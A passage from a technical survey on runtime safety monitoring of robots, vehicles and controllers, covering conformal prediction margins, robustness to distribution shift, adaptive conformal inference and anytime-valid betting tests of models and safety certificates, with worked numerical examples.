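Lindemann and colleagues tried a second method, which computes a separate margin for the predicted state at each future time and then takes the worst case. It shows which part of a requirement is in danger, but it must divide δ among the time steps. For the 200 steps of the aircraft test, each step's share is 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the margin at each step was the largest error seen in calibration. The bounds were more conservative than those of the first method.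 The researchers did not try the second method on the car because they had too few runs.

### Margins that depend on the situation

A single margin for all situations is too wide where the future is easy to predict and may be too narrow where it is hard to predict. In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) instead train a neural network to predict a low and a high quantile of the robustness from the current state. Conformal prediction then widens or narrows all these intervals by the same amount until they reach the required coverage. The monitor labels a state safe if the whole interval is above zero, unsafe if the whole interval is below zero, and risky if the interval includes zero.

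For a simulated system that delivers an anaesthetic, the intervals were meant to contain 90% of robustness values and contained 88%. The monitor classified 83% of states correctly. It labelled 14.5% risky although they were clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and the remaining 2.5% safe although they were not. The intervals were 2.7 times as wide as those from direct simulation, compared with an average of 34% wider across all systems in the study.

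The researchers drew the test states independently. When they applied the monitor to the successive states of a single run, which are not exchangeable with the calibration states, the intervals became slightly too narrow or too wide.

Even when the intervals vary in width, the coverage is only an average. As in the fog example, good results in common situations can hide poor results in rare ones, such as when a car turns at a junction where most go straight.

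*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) calibrates each kind of behaviour separately. A diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates random samples, produces many possible futures from the current state. A classifier sorts them into groups such as "left", "right" and "straight on", and each group gets its own interval and margin. The monitor can then report that going straight on would be dangerous and turning would not. A single interval for all futures would include zero in this case and be uninformative. But each group needs enough calibration runs of its own. If the classifier is learned, the guarantee applies to the groups as the classifier defines them, which may differ from the real behaviours.

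### One calibration for many requirements

Engineers may want to combine requirements after calibration, but taking the union of the requirements' intervals does not always preserve the coverage. Cairoli and colleagues (2022) propose this union for a monitor of "A and B" and state that it does preserve the coverage. If each interval fails in 10% of cases, and the failures occur in different cases, the lower of the two scores can fall outside both intervals in 20% of cases. Coverage stayed above 90% in their experiments, so the failures must have overlapped or had little effect.

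*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by calibrating on the largest error among all the basic scores. Requirements combine these scores only by taking minimums and maximums, so if no basic score is too high by more than C, no combination is either. A single margin therefore covers every requirement in the family. If engineers need the guarantee for only one requirement, they can use a smaller margin based on the scores in that requirement.

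Their monitor uses only images to estimate whether a requirement has held over the past few steps. In a simulated junction with pedestrians, one requirement was that the robot had kept enough clearance in front of it for the last 16 steps, which was almost always true. A network that directly predicted the lowest clearance over those steps needed a margin of 0.56 and failed to confirm safety at about 13% of moments. A second network, which predicted the clearance at each step before the minimum was taken, needed a margin of 2.25 and failed at 40%. A third method, which used a union bound over the steps, needed 6.68 and failed at 64%. As in the aircraft test, calibrating the final score worked better than calibrating the values used to compute it. For very short periods, the second network did slightly better than the first because its prediction task is easier.

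The study also compares two ways of drawing calibration examples from a run. One takes the error at a single random moment, which gives a guarantee for a random moment of a new run. The other takes the largest error in the whole run, which gives a guarantee for all moments of a new run together. The table shows the results on recorded traffic from the Waymo dataset, for three requirements over the last four steps and a permitted error of 10%. An alarm is any moment at which the monitor could not confirm safety, and the false-alarm rates are derived from the published figures.

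| Share of moments at which the requirement held | Misses, random moment | False alarms, random moment | Misses, whole run | False alarms, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 32% | 13% | 0% | 46% |
| 62% | 7% | 52% | 0% | 93% |
| 40% | 2% | 50% | 0% | 91% |

A bound on the share of all moments can hold even when the monitor misses many violations. In the first row, the monitor missed 32% of violations, but because violations occurred at only 4% of moments, missed violations made up 1.3% of all moments, below the permitted 10%. Calibrating on whole runs removed all misses in this test, but in the other two rows the monitor then raised the alarm at more than 90% of safe moments.

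All these margins rely on the assumption that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) relaxes this assumption.

### Calibration on successful runs

Failures are rare and can be expensive to record, so many recent monitors for robots use only successful runs for calibration. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind. Its score is higher when the robot behaves less consistently, and calibration uses the scores from whole successful runs. The simplest method reduces each run to its highest score. With 99 runs and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold is the fifth highest of these scores. A new successful run triggers an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability at most 5%.

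This bounds the false-alarm rate per run, whereas a threshold fitted to individual time steps would at best bound the rate per step.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls using the highest score simple but conservative, which here means slow to raise an alarm. If scores normally peak when the robot grips an object, the threshold must stay above that peak for the entire run, so a smaller but abnormal rise at another time goes unnoticed. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore lets the threshold vary over time while still applying the bound to each run as a whole.

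Some monitors depart from the rank argument in small ways that weaken the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) takes the ordinary quantile of the recorded values without counting the new run, so it calls its error level approximate. With 20 calibration runs and a permitted rate of 5%, the threshold becomes the second highest value instead of the highest, and the average false-alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 runs the difference would be negligible. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) averages the thresholds from 32 random divisions of the successful runs. The average varies less than a single threshold, but the rank argument does not apply to it.

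Calibration on successful runs provides no bound on missed failures, just as calibration on unsafe runs provides none on false alarms. A score that consists of random numbers makes the difference plain:

| Calibration set | Guarantee at 5% | Result with a random score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | At most 5% of violations come without an alarm | About 95% of safe runs trigger an alarm |
| Successful runs | At most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm | About 95% of failures come without an alarm |

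Only the guarantee in the first row is conservative about safety, because it limits missed violations. It requires recorded failures, but not many. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses 50 unsafe runs for each calibration.

Engineers with recordings of both unsafe and successful runs can compute a threshold from each group and compare the two. Suppose a higher score means more danger. If limiting misses on the unsafe runs requires a threshold of at most 0.4, and limiting false alarms on the successful runs requires one of at least 0.6, no threshold meets both limits. The engineers then have to accept more false alarms, accept more misses, or find a score that separates the two groups better. If the limits were instead at most 0.6 and at least 0.4, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 would meet both.

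## Calibration when conditions change

Calibration fixes a monitor's margin before operation, so the monitor's error rate changes when conditions do. Suppose a predictor overstates a car's clearance by an amount that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A margin of 1.64 metres covers 95% of these overstatements. If rain increases every overstatement by 1 metre, the same margin covers only 74%. If the predictions become more accurate, the margin is larger than necessary and causes false alarms.

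Lin and colleagues measured this effect in simulation. For their small racing car, an ordinary conformal margin with a target of 90% covered 92% of errors under normal conditions and 72% after they added strong noise to the laser sensor. In a second study, coverage fell from 83% with one other car on the track to 64% with five.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

Many monitors try to detect inputs that differ from the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Lin and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute for predicting violations, using the example of a cartpole, a pole hinged to a cart that a controller pushes left or right. The system is safe if, for 20 steps, the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre.

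The experiment used a trained neural network as the controller and varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, with 100 simulations per setting. In many settings, the motion was very unlikely under the training distribution, yet the robustness score stayed high. The controller still performed well when the mass changed, but did worse under stronger gravity and for some pole lengths. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have raised false alarms in the settings that were unfamiliar but harmless. Such a detector can also miss violations that occur in familiar situations. The racing car, for example, sometimes came too close to the walls under normal conditions.

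### A margin for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how far the distribution can move. A simple measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most Δ, then for any margin C

P(overstatement ≤ C in operation) ≥ P(overstatement ≤ C in calibration) − Δ

To cover 1 − δ of cases in operation, the margin must therefore cover 1 − δ + Δ of cases in calibration. With K calibration runs, it is the p-th smallest overstatement, where

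p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + Δ), rounded up to a whole number

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* derives this rule as a special case of a method that covers a wider family of distances. With 200 runs and δ = 5%, the margin is the 191st smallest overstatement when Δ = 0, the 195th when Δ = 2% and the 199th when Δ = 4%. The table shows the effect in the example with a standard deviation of 1 metre.

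| Permitted shift Δ | Calibration runs needed | Margin with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1.64 m |
| 2% | 33 | 1.88 m |
| 4% | 99 | 2.33 m |
| 4.9% | 999 | 3.09 m |
| 5% or more | No number is enough | Infinite |

At a total variation distance of Δ = 5%, one run in twenty could be of a kind never seen in calibration, with an error of any size. No finite margin covers that possibility, so the monitor would have to sound the alarm constantly. In the rain example, a margin of 2.64 metres would restore 95% coverage, even though the distance is 38%, far beyond the limit. This is possible because the distance measures only how much probability has moved, regardless of how far the errors have shifted.

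The paper tests the method on a simulated F-16 whose altitude readings had a noise level that rose from 3 feet in calibration to 3.5 feet in operation. With δ = 20% and an estimated distance of 14.2% between the two distributions of prediction errors, the robust margin reached the intended 80% coverage over 50 repetitions, but the ordinary margin did not.

The theorem assumes a bound on the distance between the two distributions of whole runs, but the experiments use the distance between the distributions of error scores, which is never larger and is enough for the proof. In the F-16 example, a whole run contains more than 100 independently disturbed altitudes. The distance between the distributions of runs is about 74%, and a bound that large would rule out any finite margin.

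A second test used a simulated robot arm that had to carry a box past a human inspector at moderate speed. Moving the box's starting area by 1 centimetre in both directions produces a distance of almost 10% between the starting positions, and moving it by about 2.1 centimetres would produce 20%, which is the whole permitted error.

### Knowing the distance in advance

To estimate the distance for the robot arm, the researchers drew 800 runs from each of the two conditions and compared smoothed distributions of the errors. Engineers with 800 runs from the new conditions do not need a robust margin, because they can calibrate on those runs directly. With δ = 20%, four runs are enough for a finite margin. The paper uses the estimate only to validate the method. It suggests that engineers treat the distance as a tuning parameter, as is common in robust control, but the guarantee then depends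 on a distance that nobody has measured.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also applies robust margins, to requirements about both space and time, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies them to planning among other road users. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case robustness score triggers a safety override.

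Designers can also use a small set of runs from the new conditions to reweight the recorded runs. If fog occurred in 10% of recorded runs and occurs in 40% of new ones, each recorded run in fog counts four times as much as before, and each clear run two thirds as much. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights from limited deployment data when learning temporal-logic rules from recorded runs. Reweighting works only if the weights are accurate and new runs in fog resemble the recorded ones. It cannot help with conditions that never occurred in the recordings.

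### Updating the error level during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no bound on the shift. Their method, also called adaptive conformal prediction, corrects the margin after each observed outcome. The monitor keeps a working error level, usually starting at the target δ, and updates it by the rule

level(t + 1) = level(t) + γ(δ − e(t))

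Here e(t) is 1 if the overstatement exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. The next margin is chosen to cover a share 1 − level of past overstatements. With δ = 10% and γ = 0.01, each error lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success raises the level by 0.1 points.

The level cannot drift away. Below zero, the margin becomes infinite, so no error can occur and the level rises again. Above 1, the rule counts every outcome as an error and the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up T updates then gives

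|average error − δ| ≤ (max(level(1), 1 − level(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a step size of 0.01, a starting level of 10% and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.91/10, so the bound guarantees only that the average error is within 9.1 percentage points of 10%.

However, the average error can exceed the target by at most (level(1) + γ)/(Tγ), which is 1.1 points here. It therefore lies between 0.9% and 11.1%, so a large deviation is possible only below the target, on the cautious side. Lin and colleagues use this one-sided bound. With their step size of 0.005, a run of 200 steps could still have an average error of 20.5%.

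This bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, whatever the weather or the quality of the predictor.

### Why the average does not protect a dangerous moment

Suppose a car drives onto ice and every prediction becomes too optimistic. With δ = 10% and γ = 0.01, the level starts at 10% and can take 12 consecutive errors to fall below zero. At ten predictions per second, this takes 1.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 24 metres. The monitor then sounds the alarm at every step until enough successes raise the level again. Over 1,000 steps, the average error can still meet its bound even if the car crashed during those 1.2 seconds.

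As with an ordinary conformal margin, the bound covers all errors together, so it limits neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate. Cao and colleagues point out that adaptive conformal monitors cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate that holds at every stopping time, and they propose sequential tests to provide that guarantee.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the update depend on the severity of a violation. They use the margin to restrict a controller's commands and replace e(t) with

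e(t) × (1 + β × cost)

where the cost runs from 0 for no violation to 1 for the worst, and β sets its weight. With β = 10 and the numbers above, one violation of the highest severity lowers the level by 10.9 points. The monitor becomes fully cautious after a single such event instead of 12. In the long run, the violation rate is at most δ and the average cost at most δ/β, provided that a command satisfying the margin always exists.

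In simulations of MountainCar, a standard control task, a target of 10% led to violations at 5.98% of steps with the ordinary rule and 1.53% with the new one. But with a target of 1%, the ordinary rule led to violations at 0.89% of steps, with a lower average cost and slightly better task performance. In this task, much of the new rule's benefit may therefore come from greater overall caution, which engineers could also get by lowering the ordinary rule's target.

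### The price of a tight average

A larger step size shortens the delay after a change. With γ = 0.05, three errors are enough to push the level from 10% to below zero. But it also makes the level swing more in stable conditions, and Gibbs and Candès warn that the margin can alternate between too large and too small.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that some of this instability is unavoidable. Even a perfect fixed margin with an error probability of 10% produces a random number of errors. Over 10,000 independent steps, the expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30. The adaptive rule with γ = 0.01 allows at most 11 errors above the target, however long it runs. It must therefore widen the margin after bad luck and narrow it after good luck, even if the environment has not changed.

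Gui and colleagues prove that a method can keep the average error within a permitted deviation on every sequence and still be about as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction when conditions are stable, provided the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than 1/√T. The fixed-step rule enforces a limit that shrinks as 1/T, so it must lose more accuracy in stable conditions. Their alternative uses the ordinary margin unless the average error is about to break the limit.

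Other methods aim for faster adaptation. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adjusts the step size during operation, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method constructs errors and prediction sets but keeps the same update rule. Both can respond to a change only after observing it.

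### Outcomes that the monitor cannot observe

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock market volatility, where the true value becomes available the next day. For a safety monitor, the true value becomes available only after the prediction horizon has passed. Lin and colleagues' published algorithm compares this delayed error with the current margin instead of the margin used when the monitor made the prediction, so the bound does not strictly apply to the alarms the monitor gave.

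A fallback can hide what would have happened without it. If the monitor predicts a clearance of −1 metre and braking leaves 3 metres, the prediction did not overstate safety, so the rule treats this as a success and narrows the margin. Successful interventions would therefore make the monitor less cautious. Engineers could skip the update after each alarm, but the bound would then cover only the steps without an alarm.

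The monitor also needs the true state to detect its errors. Lin and colleagues assume error-free knowledge of the machine's state, the map and all obstacles. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the same images cannot show that the predicted clearance was wrong.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) addresses systems that have only camera images. A neural network estimates how safe each action is, and the system switches to a learned backup controller when the estimate minus a margin is too low. After the next image, the system compares the old estimate with a new one and adjusts the margin. In two simulated navigation tasks, this method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold. But the guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, concerns the network's own safety estimates. If the network overlooks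 an obstacle in both images, the comparison may show no error.

### Adaptive margins with retraining

To limit the false alarms that a wide margin causes, Lin and colleagues combine it with retraining, in a procedure called incremental learning:

1. A neural network predicts the next five states from the last five, and the monitor compares the robustness of this prediction with the margin.
2. When the true robustness turns out to differ greatly from the prediction, the monitor saves the states concerned.
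3. A clustering algorithm groups the saved examples, and the researchers train an additional predictor for each new group.
4. In later operation, the monitor selects the predictor whose training data best match the latest states.

The monitor keeps the original predictor because retraining can erase earlier knowledge. In one example, the retrained network predicted the car's path better in corners but worse on straight sections.

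In the first study, the small racing car, an F1Tenth model, used 21 laser distance readings to steer through a square circuit of corridors 1.5 metres wide. It had to stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls. The researchers removed up to five readings or added noise. In the second study, a simulated race car that had been trained with one other vehicle on the track was tested with up to five. For the most severe changes, the table gives recall, precision and average warning time (at most five steps), in that order.

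| Method | Five readings missing | Strong noise | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.48 / 1.00 / 2.91 | 0.79 / 0.97 / 4.02 | 0.82 / 0.71 / 4.16 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 / 3.13 | 0.90 / 0.79 / 4.49 | 0.90 / 0.67 / 4.52 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 / 2.83 | 0.63 / 0.87 / 3.61 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 4.08 |
| Adaptive | 0.56 / 0.92 / 3.11 | 0.96 / 0.61 / 4.80 | 0.97 / 0.54 / 4.88 |
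| Adaptive with retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 / 4.75 | 0.98 / 0.79 / 4.89 | 0.98 / 0.59 / 4.93 |

The full method had the highest recall and the longest warning time in all three settings. With five other cars, the adaptive margin lowered precision and retraining recovered only part of the loss, so about four in ten alarms were still false. With five readings missing, the adaptive margin alone had the same recall as the ordinary margin. Retraining raised recall from 0.56 to 0.94 but lowered precision.

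With retraining, even the ordinary conformal margin covered 91%, 87% and 83% of errors in the three settings, up from 88%, 72% and 64%, so much of the improvement comes from the better predictor. But retraining requires data from the new conditions, so it cannot help when the machine first encounters them. The disturbances affected only the controller's inputs. The monitor received exact positions, so the results do not show how it would perform with faulty sensors.

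The figures for robust conformal prediction are doubtful. Under normal conditions, its margin covered only 41% of the F1Tenth car's errors, while the ordinary margin covered 92%. A robust margin computed from the same data is never smaller than the ordinary one, so it cannot cover fewer errors. The likely explanation is a mistake in the implementation or the reporting, which makes the comparison weak evidence about the method.

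Its guarantee would not have applied in any case, because the estimated total variation distances were all above the permitted error of 10%. Before retraining, Lin and colleagues estimated distances of 14% to 25% for the F1Tenth car and 16% to 45% for the race car. The distance exceeded the limit even under normal conditions, although some of it may be sampling error. Under strong noise, retraining made the predictions more accurate but increased the distance from 24% to 32%, because total variation also includes shifts towards smaller errors.

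## Statistical tests of the model during operation

The guarantees described so far depend on assumptions, for example that a model has the right transition probabilities or that a certificate's expected value does not rise. A monitor can test some of these assumptions while the machine operates and raise an alarm when the observations no longer fit them.

### Confidence in design-time assumptions

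Ruchkin and colleagues proposed this kind of monitoring for their underwater vehicle in 2021. They had used a verification program, Verisig, to prove that the vehicle follows the pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof relies on assumptions such as these:

- The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- It responds to commands as its model predicts, within an error bound.
- Its measurements of the distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate, within an error bound.
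- Its measurements of the distance to an obstacle are accurate, within an error bound.
- The obstacle detector misses no obstacle.
- The detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

The last three assumptions do not all matter at once. While the detector reports nothing, only a missed obstacle can cause harm. While it reports an obstacle, the measured distance and the possibility of a false detection matter instead. The explanation in the paper's text is correct, but the printed formula swaps the last two assumptions.

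The proof covers every case in which the relevant assumptions hold, so the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe. With no obstacle in view, four assumptions are relevant. If the monitor's confidence in each is 95% and they are independent, the bound is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. But murky water can invalidate several assumptions at once, so they may not be independent. Without independence, the joint probability can be anywhere from 80% to 95%, so a conservative monitor would report 80%.

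The true probability of safety may be much higher. A current that pushes the vehicle away from an obstacle violates the second assumption but makes a collision less likely. Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound could be quite conservative and cause false alarms.

Their position paper has no experiments and leaves most of the methods for computing each confidence to future work. When an assumption concerns random behaviour, computing the confidence is a statistical problem, because one surprising observation proves little. Three papers from October 2026 address this problem with tests that collect evidence over a whole run. These tests raise an alarm but do not give the probability that the assumption holds.

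### Betting against a model

Like an ordinary confidence interval, an ordinary statistical test loses its guarantee if a monitor repeats it as new data arrive. An anytime-valid test avoids this problem by keeping a running score, which statisticians describe as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the model:

1. The wealth W starts at 1.
2. Before each step, the monitor assigns a payoff e(x) ≥ 0 to every possible next state x. The bet is fair if the expected payoff is at most 1 under every probability distribution that the model allows.
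3. After the step, the monitor multiplies W by the payoff of the state that occurred.
4. It raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α.

If the model is right, the expected wealth never rises, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the run lasts. For α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. The monitor may use all earlier observations to choose each bet.

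An e-value is the payoff of a fair bet. An e-process is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when one stops it, if the hypothesis under test is true. One example is the wealth of a gambler who places only fair bets.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. According to an interval model, each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%.

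Suppose the agent always moves right, and the monitor assigns a payoff of 1.1 to a success and 0.4 to a slip. The highest expected payoff under the model is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

so the bet is fair. In the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step. At this rate, the wealth reaches 20 after ln 20 / 0.045, or about 67 steps. The actual time varies with the number of slips, because it takes about ten successes to make up for one slip. After 67 steps, about 65% of runs have triggered an alarm.

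A high expected payoff is not enough for this. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair and has an expected payoff of 1.12 in the wind, but the first slip reduces the wealth to zero permanently.

To find the best bet, the monitor divides the real probabilities by those of the closest allowed distribution. Here the real success rate is 95% and the closest allowed rate is 85%, so the payoffs are 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 for a success and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 for a failure. At its average growth rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 59 steps. Since the real probabilities are unknown in practice, the monitor uses estimates. Errors in the estimates delay the alarm but do not affect the false-alarm guarantee, because the bet is still fair.

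If the wind shifted the probabilities by only 5 percentage points, moves would succeed 80% or 70% of the time. Both values are inside the interval, so no fair bet would grow on average. No alarm is needed, because any risk computed from the worst values in the interval still holds.

### Completeness and its limits

Kurečka and colleagues prove that betting monitors can match any other monitor when the distributions that the model allows after each history form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Interval models satisfy this condition. Under it, for any monitor whose false-alarm probability is at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its alarm no later on any history the model allows. This can fail for more general sets of models, and some errors can then be detected only by other e-processes.

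The theorem doesn't tell engineers which bets to place or how long detection will take.

Even a monitor that places the best bets may not raise an alarm before the system fails. In the icy-road model, a car slides off a dry stretch with probability 1/10. Suppose the real probability is 3/10, and a monitor that can see the true state bets only on what happens after each dry stretch. The best bets multiply its wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after a slide and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 otherwise, so its wealth is at most 3 when the car slides off, and the run ends without an alarm. If the monitor carried its wealth over from one car to the next, it would need about 20 dry stretches to reach the threshold, and about six cars would have left the road by then.

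The monitor is also limited to testing what it observes. In the braking car example, a detector that often misses obstacles produces many empty readings, but so does a working detector on a clear road. Without another sensor, the monitor can hardly distinguish these cases before a collision.

Errors are easier to detect when the machine does something that is impossible under every allowed distribution. The monitor of Kurečka and colleagues then raises an alarm immediately, as it would for the readings "dry, dry" on the icy road.

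### Learning what to bet on

Earlier monitors choose their bets in two ways. Transition-wise monitors estimate the probability of every transition separately. They can eventually find the best bets, but only after the system has visited each state many times. Scoring-rule monitors rate how well each prediction matched the outcome and pool these ratings across all states. They learn faster but ignore which state occurred.

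Averaging can hide an error completely. On the windy line, slips occur on 45% of moves to the left and 5% of moves to the right. If the agent moves left and right equally often, the average slip rate is 25%, exactly the centre of the model's interval. A scoring-rule monitor then detects no error, because the less likely outcome occurs as often as predicted.

Kurečka and colleagues compared the approaches on a line of 13 cells with an agent that moves left 90% of the time. Their own monitor also uses the agent's coordinates, so it can learn that the wind blows to the right everywhere.

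| Monitor | Average steps to alarm, best fixed setting | Average steps to alarm while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the real probabilities | 130 | – |
| Uses coordinates | 175 | 350 |
| Scoring rule | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | – | 2,100 |

The new monitor is a mixture that divides its initial wealth equally among 300 betting strategies, each with different fixed weights for the features of the next state, and adds up their wealth. The total is still the wealth of a gambler who places fair bets. If one strategy multiplies its share by 6,000, the total reaches 20 even if all the others lose everything. In the earlier example with 59 steps, a mixture that contained the best strategy would need at most about 170 at the same growth rate.

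The paper also proves a bound on how much log wealth an idealised mixture of infinitely many strategies loses relative to the best single strategy. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the loss becomes negligible when the alarm requires a great deal of evidence. The bound is weak at ordinary thresholds. With two features between −1 and 1 and 1,000 steps, it allows a loss of more than 16, while an alarm at α = 5% requires a log wealth of only 3.

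### Results on 925 simulated cases

The evidence for the mixture at ordinary thresholds therefore comes from experiments. Kurečka and colleagues tested it on 18 Markov chains and five grid worlds, varying the model errors and interval widths. This gave 925 cases, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps. They extended the earlier monitors to interval models for the comparison and set α to 5% throughout.

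The false-alarm rate per run stayed below 5% in each of the 148 cases where the model allowed the real behaviour. In the other 777 cases, an ideal monitor that knew the real probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 of 233,100 runs and missed the model's error in the remaining 10% or so.

The mixture missed 5.0% of the runs that the ideal monitor detected, while the scoring-rule monitor missed 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. In these same runs, the mixture raised its alarm earlier than the scoring-rule monitor in 35.3% and later in 11.6%. It was earlier than the transition-wise monitor in 20.4% and later in 12.0%. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

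The choice of features mattered more in the grid worlds. A mixture that used the agent's coordinates detected almost twice as many runs as one that used only the predicted probabilities, and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor. This comparison favours the new method, because the error was a uniform wind, which coordinates describe well. An engineer who doesn't know what might go wrong may choose less helpful features.

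Many of the errors in the Markov chains were drastic. One swapped the most and least likely outcomes of every state, and another put almost all the probability on a single random outcome. Detection rates for small changes in a real machine could be much lower.

### Testing a certificate instead of a model

A safety proof based on a certificate requires only that the expected change in the certificate's value stay within a limit as the machine moves. Giacobbe and colleagues test this condition directly. Their monitor needs no transition probabilities, and an error in the model does not trigger an alarm if the certificate still holds.

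The example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 units forward with probability 3/4 or slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. This proves that the robot eventually arrives. But on a hill between 7 and 3 units from the target, the robot slips more often, so the certificate no longer falls as fast as the proof requires.

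After each step, the monitor computes a score:

score = (observed change − allowed change) / loss bound

The allowed change is −0.005 and the loss bound is 0.02, so a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. The average score on level ground is zero. The monitor stakes a fraction λ of its wealth, which is then multiplied by 1 + λ × score. With λ = 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9. If the hill raises the slip probability to 1/2 at its steepest point, the wealth would reach 20 after about 38 steps there.

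The robot takes about 600 steps over level ground to reach the hill. With the same stake there, the monitor's wealth would shrink to 0.03% of the initial amount by then, at the average rate of loss. The monitor therefore chooses its stakes from past scores and stakes nothing when those scores suggest no violation. It also keeps part of its wealth in reserve and regularly opens new accounts that carry no earlier losses.

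### The loss bound as an assumption

A score below −1 could make the wealth negative, which would invalidate the proof. Before each step, the monitor therefore needs a bound on how far the certificate can fall below the allowed change. For the robot, the loss bound of 0.02 is valid as long as no forward step is longer than 0.025. If the robot could slide further than that downhill, the false-alarm guarantee might no longer hold.

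If the step length is unknown, the monitor can use the fact that the distance never falls below zero. The loss bound is then the current distance, which is 5 at the steepest point, and each step changes the wealth by at most 0.2%. In this version, Giacobbe and colleagues also replace the allowed change with zero. If the hill stops the robot's progress at that point, the expected change is zero, so the monitor gains no evidence even though the certificate's condition fails.

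Under these assumptions, the probability of an alarm before the first violation of the certificate's condition is at most a chosen level δ. Giacobbe and colleagues also give a sufficient number of steps for detection. If the scores never exceed 1 and average at least ε throughout a violation, an account that holds all the wealth and stakes ε/2 raises the alarm with probability 1 − γ within

N = (8/ε²) × ln(1/(δγ))

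steps. With δ = γ = 5%, this is about 30,000 steps for ε = 0.04 and 480,000 for ε = 0.01. A violation a quarter as strong needs 16 times as many steps.

### Detection of broken certificates

The experiments include three simulated systems for which the researchers could calculate the true violations: a heated building, a pair of water tanks, and a moving mass steered to rest by a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller. The monitors predicted the next score from all stored scores equally, mainly from recent ones, or mainly from those recorded in nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs each version detected with δ = 5%, with median delays in steps in brackets.

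| Change | Average score during violations | Steps with a violation | All scores | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 0.015 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 0.031 | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 35% of steps | 0.006 | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 45% of steps | 0.006 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
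| LQR, control 5% weaker | 0.010 | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| LQR, control 20% weaker | 0.038 | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

The certificate for the building fails only at some temperatures and holds on average over the run. A monitor that pools all scores therefore doesn't detect the violation, but one that compares nearby states detects it in every run. In the fifth row, the condition fails at every step, yet each monitor misses the violation in more than half of the runs, which lasted up to 32,768 steps. The violation is too small to distinguish reliably from random variation.

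The researchers also changed the conditions for 16 learned pairs of controllers and certificates. The version that used nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the other two did so in about 11%. The researchers did not calculate the true violations for these runs, so a run without an alarm is not necessarily a miss.

### Learned barriers and a moving threshold

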